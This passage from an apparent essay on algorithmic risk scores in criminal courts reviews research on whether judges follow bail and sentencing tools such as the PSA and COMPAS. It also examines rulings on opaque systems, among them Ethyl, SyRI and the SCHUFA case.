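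Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), argues that criminal courts should recognise no special privilege for trade secrets. Trade secret protection usually exists to stop competitors from copying a product, and a defendant is not a competitor. Her proposal allows for protective orders, though an expert might still leak the formula. She thinks the defendant should not have to bear that risk.

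Legislatures can also settle who decides. ProPublica reports that a Louisiana law pushed by Governor Jeff Landry gives much of the parole board's power to an algorithm called TIGER, which doesn't account for prisoners' efforts to reform. This may be harsher than anything New York's board did with COMPAS, but the legislature made the transfer by statute, and voters know whom to blame.

A court should not overestimate the leverage a vendor gains from being able to withhold its cooperation. When a murder defendant in Pennsylvania asked to see the code of a DNA program called TrueAllele, the judge refused, partly because the developer might then decline to testify and so weaken the prosecution's case. The state needed that evidence to prove who had committed the crime. Under *Loomis*, by contrast, every sentence must be supported by reasons other than the COMPAS score. Unless a statute requires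 her to consider a score, as Kentucky's does, a judge can disregard a secret one and still impose any sentence she could lawfully have imposed with it.

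## Whether judges follow the scores

If a tool really answers the question of how dangerous a defendant is, judges who see its scores should decide differently from judges who do not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research on this, most of it American, and concluded that scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They also found no evidence that judges rely on the tools too much. These findings count against the third premise of the transfer argument, at least as a description of what usually happens.

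Their review separates how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided judge, and how its advice changes what judges decide. A tool can predict better than judges do and still have no influence on their decisions. One study of bail cases estimated that a machine learning model could have cut the rate of crime (mainly missed hearings) by up to 24.7 per cent if it had chosen whom to release. But this was a simulation, and judges who distrusted the model might have ignored its advice.

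The estimated size of the effects depends on which studies one trusts. The review cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies, in which the odds of incarceration with a risk tool were 0.63 times the odds without one. If courts had previously incarcerated half of all defendants, the share would fall to about 39 per cent, a larger change than the review's word "small" suggests. However, more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias. A court that adopts a tool may also be trying to jail fewer people in other ways, and a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the tool's effect from the effect of those other efforts.

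### Kentucky and Virginia

Early research on Kentucky's bail judges found a good deal of resistance to the state's risk assessment tool. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, among other evidence, to support the claim that American judges frequently override recommendations to release people. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), Kentucky's tool did not increase releases overall.

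Later work on Kentucky shows that the recommendations still influenced judges in some cases. Judges received a recommendation for some defendants and not for others, so Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, could compare defendants with the same calculated risk. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. If judges would have been lenient with 50 out of 100 such defendants without the recommendation, they would have been lenient with 65 to 70 with it.

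This is the best evidence for the narrow version of the transfer argument, which concerns the cut-off. The defendants compared were equally risky, so whoever set the cut-off for a lenient recommendation changed what happened to some of them.

The judges may still have been thinking for themselves. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation lets a judge who releases a man share the blame if he commits a crime. She may have wanted to release him all along. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model the opposite pressure, in which a judge treats the recommendation as a default and hesitates to overrule a high-risk rating. In both accounts, the recommendation can change her decision without changing her opinion of the defendant. That is a problem for independent judgement, because she could hardly give fear of blame as a reason in open court.

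Virginia gave its sentencing judges a tool in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and another economist, Jennifer Doleac, found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, according to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). A study of only the average sentence could have missed this influence, because the two effects partly cancel out.

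The Virginia judges did not always follow the scores, though. They were lenient with young defendants who had high scores, and they used the tool less over time. This leniency may have prevented an injustice, since Pruss notes that young people would have received longer sentences if the judges had followed the tool. But judges also used their discretion unjustly, sentencing Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

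### Two randomised trials

The first randomised trial of a risk tool with real judges ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the PSA for everyone who came to a first bail hearing, but gave the judge the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, under which the defendant only has to promise to return.

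Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A slightly updated version of the same data, published by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, shows what the overall figure concealed:

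| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds, all cases | 705 of 943 | 705 of 948 |
| Signature bonds where the tool recommended one | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The number of signature bonds was the same, but they went to somewhat different people. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often.

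The table also confirms that the rate at which judges agree with a tool overstates its influence. Judges who had not seen the tool's recommendation still made the decision it recommended in almost 70 per cent of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 per cent as the rate at which judges who received the PSA followed it, but in these data that is the rate for judges who did not receive it.

The final results for the whole trial revised the early finding. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new arrests, like the invented car thief, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the court had the PSA and 58 per cent when it did not. Most of the difference came from cash bail of $500 or less, which 30 per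 cent received with the PSA and 19 per cent without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial a null result, which still holds for defendants' later behaviour, but the final results show an effect on judges' decisions.

About 28 per cent of defendants in the PSA group were arrested again, compared with 27 per cent in the other group. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the tool distinguished poorly between risky and safe defendants in Dane County, and that bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that the choice of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants.

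A second trial took place in four Utah counties, where judges set bail without a hearing. They read the charges, a police officer's sworn account of a paragraph or two, and whatever criminal record they look up. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases and found that the judges did not rely heavily on the score, even though they had little else to go on. In 52.7 per cent of the cases without the PSA, the judge imposed cash bail although the tool would have recommended release. With the PSA, the figure was 46.1 per cent. On these numbers, judges released about 20 per cent of the people whom the tool recommended for release when the judges had not seen the recommendation, and 28 per cent when they had.

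Judges' overall agreement with the recommendations in Utah rose from about 42 to 48 per cent, nearly the same increase as in Dane County. If the recommendations had decided every case, agreement would have risen to 100 per cent in both places. Showing them to judges closed about a fifth of the gap between initial and full agreement in Dane County and a tenth in Utah.

Where a score changed a decision, neither trial can show how. The judge may have been undecided and treated the score as one more piece of evidence, or she may have copied the recommendation. In Dane County the lawyers also received the PSA, so a prosecutor's argument may have persuaded her when the printout alone would not have. A judge's response to a score may also depend on how many of her cases come with one, a possibility that *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates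 using the Dane County data. If it does, a trial that provides scores in half the cases could give a wrong estimate of their effect in a court that provides them in all.

### Judges who already follow a formula

Judges and the PSA probably agree so often partly because they use the same few facts. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*. They fitted a small decision tree to each magistrate's record, which reached each answer after at most five yes-or-no questions. For 17 of the 21, the tree reproduced at least 85 per cent of the decisions. Age was an important factor for every magistrate, as it is in the PSA.

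But the magistrates used different formulas. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike about 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for two different magistrates. One pair disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

The 85 per cent figure excludes about 18 per cent of the decisions, which the researchers first removed because no good tree could predict them. They checked 100 of these by hand and traced all of them to errors on forms, charges in other counties, or details that the magistrate knew but the data did not include. In one pair of cases, two men faced the same class of assault charge against a family member, and the magistrate released one but not the other, because the other's attack had been more serious. Manchanda and colleagues treat such cases as noise, which makes sense if the aim is to find a magistrate's usual rule, but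 these cases are the first place to look for independent judgement.

The study did not test the effect of a risk score, but it bears on the transfer argument. A judge whose decisions look mechanical may be following a rule of her own, so finding a formula in her decisions does not prove that it came from a tool's builder. She may also have been following someone else before the tool arrived. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research from 1975 on judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a court like that, a risk tool might shift influence away from the prosecutor rather than the judge.

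### The tool nobody looked at

In July 2020 Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool, separate from the random forest that its parole board has used. It gives a defendant between 0 and 18 points, including 5 for being under 21. Pruss interviewed 15 of the state's criminal judges, along with probation officers and staff of the sentencing commission that built the tool. Only two judges said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed what they did. One judge did not believe such a tool was in use and phoned a supervisor during the interview to check.

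The judges gave several reasons. Some had never learned where the result appeared on the sentencing form. About half worried that a formula ignores a defendant's humanity, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most were not hostile to data. A slight majority supported using risk tools somewhere in criminal justice, and the judges' main complaint was that this tool was useless.

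Its design explains much of that. After years of public criticism, the commission decided not to show judges the score. If a defendant's risk is low or high, the form displays only the words "Additional Information", as a suggestion that the judge order a report on them. Judges already had settled habits about ordering these reports, and many found the reports unhelpful.

Only 17 per cent of the judges whom Pruss approached agreed to take part, but the commission's own analysis also found that the tool had not changed how often judges ordered reports. The finding is therefore probably sound, but it is weak evidence about tools that print "high risk" at the top of a page, because the judges in this case never saw a score they could defer to.

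### Departing for a reason

Frequent departures from a tool's recommendations count against a transfer of power to its builder, who is hardly deciding cases where judges do the opposite of what the tool recommends. But judges can ignore a tool without scrutinising it. The Pennsylvania judges kept their power to decide, yet most of them would not have noticed if the tool had been wrong about every defendant.

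To evaluate departures, researchers need to know what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this problem using the random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges therefore receive similar defendants, so the defendants whom only lenient judges release provide evidence about those whom strict judges detain.

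NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* covers pretrial decisions in an American city from October 2016. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have. Most did no better than if they had rejected recommendations at random. The other 10 per cent, only about six of the 62 judges in the study, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

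These few judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less to striking events. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, although the address predicted little about how those defendants would behave. All 62 judges had the power to depart from the scores and many were ready to use it, but most could not recognise a good reason to do so.

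*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) also found that many departures from the recommendations achieved little. About 15 per cent of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. The most compliant judges released over three times as many defendants as the least compliant, but their defendants did not reoffend more. Half of the variation between judges could not be explained by anything the researchers could observe about them.

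Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate, however, that always following the tool's recommendations in Dane County would have led to more errors than the judges made, especially by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble. Whether departing from a tool's recommendations does harm therefore depends on the tool as well as the judge.

The Utah judges also seem to have known something about defendants' risk that the PSA scores did not capture. Among people whom the tool would have recommended for release, 9.8 per cent of those the judge released without bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0 per cent of those who got cash bail. The comparison is rough, since bail or time in jail may itself have affected what people did.

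Accuracy is also an incomplete test of a judge's reasons. She may accept that a man has a 45 per cent chance of being rearrested and release him anyway, because the likely offence is minor. If the police later arrest him for shoplifting, a study of accuracy will count her decision as a mistake, even though she made the kind of value judgement the law asks of her.

### Automation bias and the promise of human oversight

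Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a judge overlooks an obvious threat to a woman whose risk the tool rates as low. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a judge detains a man for old convictions that aren't on his criminal record.

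Governments often promise that a human will catch such errors. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on government use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that a human has discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that these policies do not work as promised. People in many occupations defer to automated systems even after training, and when they do override an algorithm, they usually make the result worse. Overseeing a tool is also difficult because an agency adopts it for predicting better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge when it is wrong. The promise of oversight makes a poor tool look safe and shifts blame from those who chose it to whoever made the final decision. Green's example from the courts is *Loomis*, where the judges relied on discretion and written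 cautions to make a questionable score acceptable.

The evidence that judges make harmful overrides is stronger than the evidence that they defer to risk assessment tools. Green accepts that American judges regularly reject a tool's advice, and the later trials support this. In a laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, even lay participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing a tool's advice. Angelova and colleagues' study strengthened the evidence of harmful overrides, but Dane County is a clear exception.

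Green also describes an effect that would not show up in a count of departures. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk assessment led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations. A sentencing judge might reject a particular score and still begin to treat the sentence mainly as a question of future danger. The tool would then have helped make the second premise of the transfer argument true, by making the decision depend on risk.

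Discretion can also move to someone else. The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin observed a large police department and a criminal court, and found that professionals often resisted algorithms. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports that where professionals did adopt them, discretion tended to shift to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation. Some Catalan prison staff, for instance, said that colleagues worded the evidence to push a rating up or down. In that case the judge may have lost some influence to a prison officer and none to the tool's builder.

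Green proposes that agencies publicly justify each tool before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. A court would then have to show that judges notice when a score is wrong.

### How to detect a transfer

Withholding scores at random measures how much a tool changes decisions, even if judges are unaware of its influence. The trials in Wisconsin and Utah did this for the PSA, but their results may not apply to COMPAS, RisCanvi or VioGén. The Spanish police usually keep VioGén's risk bands, and the Catalan judges have described their own reasoning, but neither kind of evidence shows what anyone would have decided without the tools.

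The comparison suggested earlier, between people just above and just below a cut-off, can be made from records without an experiment. Suppose a tool scores people from 0 to 100 and labels everyone with 60 or more "high risk". Suppose also that judges detain 30 per cent of people who score 58, 31 per cent of those who score 59, 45 per cent of those who score 60 and 46 per cent of those who score 61. People who score 60 can hardly be much more dangerous than people who score 59, so the label probably causes most of the 14-point jump. The test fails if staff who know the cut-off nudge people's scores across it, or if the law attaches some other consequence to the same score.

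To test scrutiny directly, researchers would have to plant errors in mock files and count how many judges catch them. Imagine a file about a man arrested for theft. A report gives him a 5 for new arrests and recommends supervision, and the judge must decide whether to release him without conditions. The researchers prepare three versions:

- In the first, the score is correct, because the man has several convictions.
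- In the second, the score is wrong. The report counts convictions that belong to another man with the same name, and the criminal record in the file shows this.
- The third is the same as the second, but without the report.

In each of three courts, 300 judges take part and each reads one version, so 100 judges read each. These are invented results for the number who release the man without conditions:

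| | Correct score | Wrong score | Clean record, no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 5 | 8 | 80 |
| Court B | 40 | 43 | 45 |
| Court C | 10 | 70 | 80 |

In Court A, 80 judges would have released the man on his record alone, but seeing a wrong score as well reduced that number by 72. These judges let the tool decide, so they would pass on almost any mistake its builder made. Most of Court C's judges check the score, and they usually follow it when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. The error still affects about ten decisions in 100.

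Court B shows why the number of departures is misleading. Its judges reject the recommendation about 40 per cent of the time whether the score is right or wrong, and the difference of three between the two versions could easily be due to chance. If 5 per cent of real reports contained an error like this one, Court B would depart from the tool in about 40 per cent of cases, Court C in 13 per cent and Court A in 5 per cent. An inspector who saw only those figures would conclude that Court B was the most vigilant, although its judges hardly ever catch a mistake.

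Judges who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than they would on a busy morning, so the test would probably make them look more careful than they usually are. The test also works only for errors that a judge could find in the file. If the vendor's secret weights are wrong, even the judges of Court C will follow the score.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment with judges, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list no similar study. The experiment with Florida judges described earlier came close, but it used a piece of research with planted flaws rather than a flawed risk score, and most of the flaws made no difference.

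The nearest equivalent happened by accident, at an American hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A technical fault sometimes caused the tool to show call workers the wrong risk score. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that the workers followed its recommendations less often in those cases, which suggests that people can resist a wrong score in their everyday work. But the call workers could compare the score with other information about the family. A bail judge in Utah, with a list of charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, would often have much less information.

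## How courts have ruled on systems they could not inspect

A judge has to rule on a defendant's challenge to a risk score even when the judge cannot assess the score. American judges argued about how to rule on what they could not assess in a case about petrol, decades before risk software became an issue.

### Lead in petrol

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon by 1979. The Clean Air Act allowed this if exhaust fumes "will endanger the public health". Refiners and makers of lead additives challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. A panel ruled for the companies, but in *Ethyl Corp. v EPA* (1976) the full court upheld the order by five votes to four.

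The EPA accepted that nobody had shown the fumes to be harmful on their own, but argued that they added to the lead people already took in from food, water and paint. The evidence was mixed. One study of 1,935 city dwellers found at most three with more lead in their blood than the EPA considered prudent. Others found raised levels in people who worked near car exhausts, and lead-contaminated dust on the hands of inner-city children.

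David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal both voted to uphold the order, but they disagreed about how a court should review evidence of this kind.

Bazelon thought judges should review the agency's procedure rather than weigh the studies themselves. He called review by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable, because judges on opposite sides would each give a plausible but simplistic account of which studies mattered. If the agency had to disclose its evidence, organise it and answer its critics, he thought, scientists and the public could find the mistakes. He did not rule out striking down an irrational decision, but he thought judges should be more reluctant to do so the less they understood the evidence.

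Leventhal replied that judges should show restraint but had no right to give up reviewing agency decisions. Congress had granted agencies wide powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them. Judges already learned the technology they needed in patent cases. They had to learn only enough to tell whether the agency's decision was irrational, not become experts or pick the best study. Leventhal thought no review would be better than a charade in which a court approved something it had not examined.

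The other opinions in the case contain evidence for both men's views. The EPA had criticised the study of 1,935 people for not properly accounting for other sources of lead. The dissenting judges noticed that this flaw mattered if the question was whether lead in the air raises lead in the blood, but not if the question was how many adults had raised levels. The majority refused to draw conclusions about children in general from a study of eight children by a scientist at Ethyl, one of the companies in the case. Neither point requires any knowledge of chemistry, and a judge could ask in the same way whether a fault in a validation study affects the particular figure she relies on.

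Nine judges had the same evidence and split almost evenly on whether it supported the order, much as Bazelon would have predicted. Part of their disagreement was over how much certainty the words "will endanger" legally required.

A judge reviewing a risk score can do much of what Leventhal asked for, since she needs no technical training to check the inputs, the outcome and the error rates. Bazelon's approach suits harder checks, such as whether complex software computes what its makers claim, because it leaves them to people who can carry them out. But both men assumed that somebody outside the agency could see the evidence, because Leventhal's approach requires judges to read it and Bazelon's requires scientists to criticise it. A judge therefore cannot justify accepting a secret score by citing Bazelon's doubts about judges' abilities.

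The U.S. Supreme Court soon took away much of Bazelon's remedy. In *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), a case about nuclear waste, it held that if an agency has met the statute's minimum procedural requirements, a court may not overturn its rule because the judges think another procedure would have been better. This limits what American courts can demand of agencies that make rules, but it does not stop a judge in a bail case from asking for a tool's error rates, because she is running her own hearing.

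### Deference at the frontier of science

The nuclear waste dispute returned to the Supreme Court five years later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told the boards that license power plants to assume that waste sealed underground would release nothing harmful. Bazelon, writing for the appeals court, held this instruction unlawful because it prevented the boards from considering how uncertain the assumption was.

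In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v NRDC* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. The Court said the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", and that a court reviewing such predictions, rather than simple findings of fact, "must generally be at its most deferential". A judge who read only this sentence might conclude that courts should accept any risk score from a government agency.

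But the Court also relied on the assumption's limited purpose, since the commission did not intend to use it to choose a disposal site or method. The assumption was also only one line in a table, and the commission had deliberately overestimated the harm in other lines. For instance, the table assumed that the fuel containers would corrode and all the gases escape before anyone sealed the site. The Court warned judges not to exaggerate the importance of a single line. A defendant who complains only that the PSA gives too many points for a pending charge might get the same answer, since the PSA may give too few for another factor. But a judge can give that answer only if she can see how many points the PSA gives for every factor.

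The commission had also documented its reasoning. The record included more than 1,100 pages of prepared testimony and another 1,200 pages of hearings, and the commission had published staff studies and explained why it thought the uncertainties were small. The Court still asked whether the commission had considered the relevant factors and drawn a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Nobody can answer that question about a cut-off unless someone has recorded the reasons for it.

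Risk scores can also be tested sooner than nuclear waste storage. The commission could not count leaks because no permanent repository existed, but a prison service can count how many people reoffend within two years of release. If it has not done so, the uncertainty comes from its own failure to check, which is a poor reason for a court to defer to it.

In *Baltimore Gas*, the Court deferred to predictions within the commission's "area of special expertise". New York's parole board, which did not know how COMPAS had calculated a prisoner's score, had no comparable expertise in the score. Any such expertise belonged to the vendor, to whom courts owe no special deference under *Baltimore Gas*. *Loper Bright*, which ended deference to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes, did not concern scientific predictions like the commission's.

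### A fraud detector the state would not explain

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to detect fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. The tool linked files from several public bodies and flagged people whose data suggested an increased risk of fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. A report about a person could stay on a register for two years, and prosecutors and the police could ask to be told about it. Officials had no duty to inform the person.

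NJCM, a Dutch human rights organisation, and other groups sued the state, saying that SyRI used deep learning, a form of machine learning, to search the data of large numbers of people. The state said that it only compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. The Hague District Court (2020) wrote that it could not assess the state's description because the state had not disclosed the model or anything else that would let the court verify it. For its judgment, the court assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law would permit it.

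The state outlined the model in court. SyRI gave points for certain indicators of risk, with more points for rarer ones, and ignored anyone whose total fell below a cut-off. The state said that an inspectorate had validated the model, but the court saw no validation. This was a serious gap, because rare behaviour is not necessarily suspicious. The government had mentioned people who rent several garages and register several vehicles in a short time. Even if only one person in a thousand does this, it is no evidence of fraud if honest people are as likely to do it as fraudsters. Only a comparison with known cases could show whether the points were justified.

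The court accepted that the state had a strong reason to fight fraud, which cost hundreds of millions of euros. But in February 2020 it ruled that the law violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court could not conclude that the intrusion was proportionate without insight into the indicators and the model, or compensating safeguards. A human check for false positives did not change the ruling, because the state also kept the method of final selection secret.

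The state did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. The court found only a risk of discriminatory effects, though Privacy First writes that SyRI had them. The state had used SyRI only in areas it considered problem districts, and the court thought the system might make links based on poverty or an immigration background. The court could not assess whether the law did enough to prevent this.

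In the SyRI case, the judges' ignorance of the system counted against the state, which had caused it. Under human rights law, a state that interferes with private life has to justify the interference, so a gap in the evidence weakens the state's case. But a defendant who contests his own risk score often has the burden of proof himself. In *Loomis*, for instance, the same kind of gap hurt the defendant, who could not prove that the judge had relied on his sex. People who want to use the reasoning in SyRI would probably do better to challenge the law that introduces a tool than to challenge one person's score.

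The state defended its secrecy by arguing that people would change their behaviour if they knew the indicators. This might be a good argument for hiding how inspectors find fraud, but it is much weaker for most risk scores. A defendant cannot change his age or past convictions to lower his PSA score. He can start coming to court on time, but the court wants him to do that. The argument is stronger for items such as whether a prisoner accepts responsibility for his crime, because he could learn what to say.

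### Self-learning systems and the right to a remedy

SyRI failed because one government withheld information. In June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered opacity that disclosure might not resolve. The case concerned a directive on airline passenger data. Kuşkonmaz explains in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* that the directive provides for processing this data to fight terrorism and serious crime. Authorities may compare passengers with criteria set in advance, and a match can lead to further checks.

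The CJEU did not strike the directive down, which EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022). But the court interpreted the requirement of "pre-determined" criteria strictly. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, it held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of those criteria, without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of such technology might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, which could deprive passengers of their right to an effective judicial remedy under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

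The second point supports the idea that opacity can damage a court's function as well as the defendant's ability to argue his case. If nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, a judge can hear his challenge to the match but has little to review. A court faces the same problem when a prison refuses leave because of a risk band from a model that nobody can explain.

However, the court's two points concern different properties of software. A random forest like the one Pennsylvania's parole board has used may be very hard to understand, but its trees need not change after the developers finish building it. A program could also recalculate the weights of a short checklist every night without human review and publish them in the morning, so that anyone could follow the calculation. A ban on self-learning systems would cover the checklist but might not cover the random forest, whereas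 the concern about remedies applies mainly to the forest.

The court was also interpreting the words of a directive, not reviewing a particular self-learning program, so it did not have to decide how much explanation is enough or whether good error rates could make up for a missing explanation. A judge could use those rates to see how often the program is wrong about people like the passenger, but not to tell him why it had selected him.

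### Missing proof

The Supreme Court of Canada decided *Ewert v Canada* (2018) without inspecting the tools that had rated an Indigenous prisoner as high risk. The problem was that nobody had adequately shown that the tools, which left out cultural factors relevant to Indigenous people, worked for Indigenous prisoners. Even the complete source code would not have shown whether they did. In *Loomis*, nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin either, but the court there required only a written warning.

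A judge can rule on missing validation more easily than on the design of a formula. She only has to ask whether anyone can produce a study that includes people like the prisoner, without deciding whether the tool is biased or choosing between two statisticians. But an agency could satisfy her with a poor study. Bazelon's problem would then return, since most judges will find it hard to tell whether the study is good enough.

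Disclosure orders take more effort but can go further. In *Flores v Stanford*, the New York parole case, the court made the owner of COMPAS show its models to the prisoners' expert under a duty of confidentiality. This combines parts of both approaches from *Ethyl*. The judge left the technical work to the expert, as Bazelon would have wished, but she would still have to learn enough to follow the expert's answer.

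### A ruling that software may have written

T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer licensed in California, was a party to a divorce case in Nevada. The judge, Mari Parlade, denied five of his motions together as frivolous on the ground that they did not include the words "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES", which a local rule required. Yona reports in *No Can Sue* that Phillips said he had included the words, though not in capitals. Phillips inferred that artificial intelligence had reviewed the motions and missed the heading, and that Parlade had not read them herself.

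Phillips sued the judge in federal court. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, but he argued that a judge who hands over the whole decision to software has not performed a judicial act. This is the most extreme form of the transfer argument, in which no human judgement remains.

On 12 August 2026 Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) reproduces her main reasoning. She asked whether the act was a normal judicial function and took place in Parlade's chambers, and whether the dispute concerned a case before Parlade and arose from dealing with her in her official capacity. Navarro concluded that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function", and that Phillips had cited no authority showing that Parlade lacked all jurisdiction.

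Nobody established that Parlade had used AI, and Navarro did not need to decide whether Parlade had, because the claim would have failed even if the allegation were true. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation.

The heading was weak evidence in any case. Suppose that software alone decides 50 of 1,000 motions like these and misses a heading in ordinary type half the time, so that it wrongly rejects 25. If human readers make the same mistake once in ten motions, they wrongly reject 95 of the other 950. Software would be responsible for 25 of the 120 mistaken rulings, or 21 per cent. If people make the mistake only once in a hundred motions, software's share rises to about 72 per cent. To support his inference, Phillips would therefore have needed evidence of how often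 busy court staff overlook a heading.

Under the ruling, Judge Joe, who always adopts his program's answer, would probably be safe from a lawsuit for damages, but his sentences would not necessarily be lawful. Judicial immunity also protects judges who act maliciously, without making their rulings valid. The law professor Eugene Volokh notes in Reason that a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. An appeal court could consider whether anyone had exercised judgement, which Navarro did not have to decide.

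The case is also a poor test of the broader argument. Phillips represented himself, and a magistrate judge had already listed the case as at least his tenth federal lawsuit about alleged misconduct connected with state courts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025). None had succeeded. The trial-level ruling against him does not bind other courts, but it shows how the law can treat a decision as the judge's own simply because she issued it.

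### When a score is itself the decision

In 2023 the CJEU came close to the opposite view in a case about a bank loan. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

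The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. SCHUFA's defence would have prevented OQ from using either right. SCHUFA knew how the score worked but said the lender had made the decision. On that view, SCHUFA had no duty to explain the score to OQ, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the score worked.

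In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the judges closed this gap by treating the score as a decision in its own right. They applied three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The judges interpreted the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating a probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. It must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did. It made no difference that a bank employee might handle the application afterwards, because the condition applied to how SCHUFA produced the score.
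3. It must have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. According to the German court that referred the case, a score that was too low led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", so the effect was significant.

The score therefore counts as an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The judges thought a narrower reading would let companies get round the law by splitting one decision between two of them. An agency may make such decisions only if an exception applies, such as a law that authorises them and protects the person's rights. Those protections must at least let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human at the agency intervene.

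The ruling made the company that calculates the score responsible for it, because that company has the information OQ needed. Mondaq, a site for legal articles, gets this main point wrong. It describes the ruling as holding that SCHUFA's customer has engaged in automated decision-making if the customer draws strongly on the score.

The judges accepted that the bank's refusal might also be an automated decision. On this view, two bodies can each make a decision about the same loan. SCHUFA supports the claim that a toolmaker can share responsibility for a decision without taking it away from the person who signs it. This is weaker than the transfer argument's claim that a court's function has passed to the body that built the tool. Shared responsibility would still be enough for many defendants, since they mainly need someone who can explain the score and correct it.

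### Could the test apply to courts?

The GDPR generally does not apply when police, prosecutors or criminal courts process data to prevent or punish crime. A separate 2016 EU directive applies instead, and it contains a similar ban on decisions based solely on automated processing. The SCHUFA judgment did not interpret that directive, so extending the judgment's test to criminal risk scores would require another ruling or an argument by analogy.

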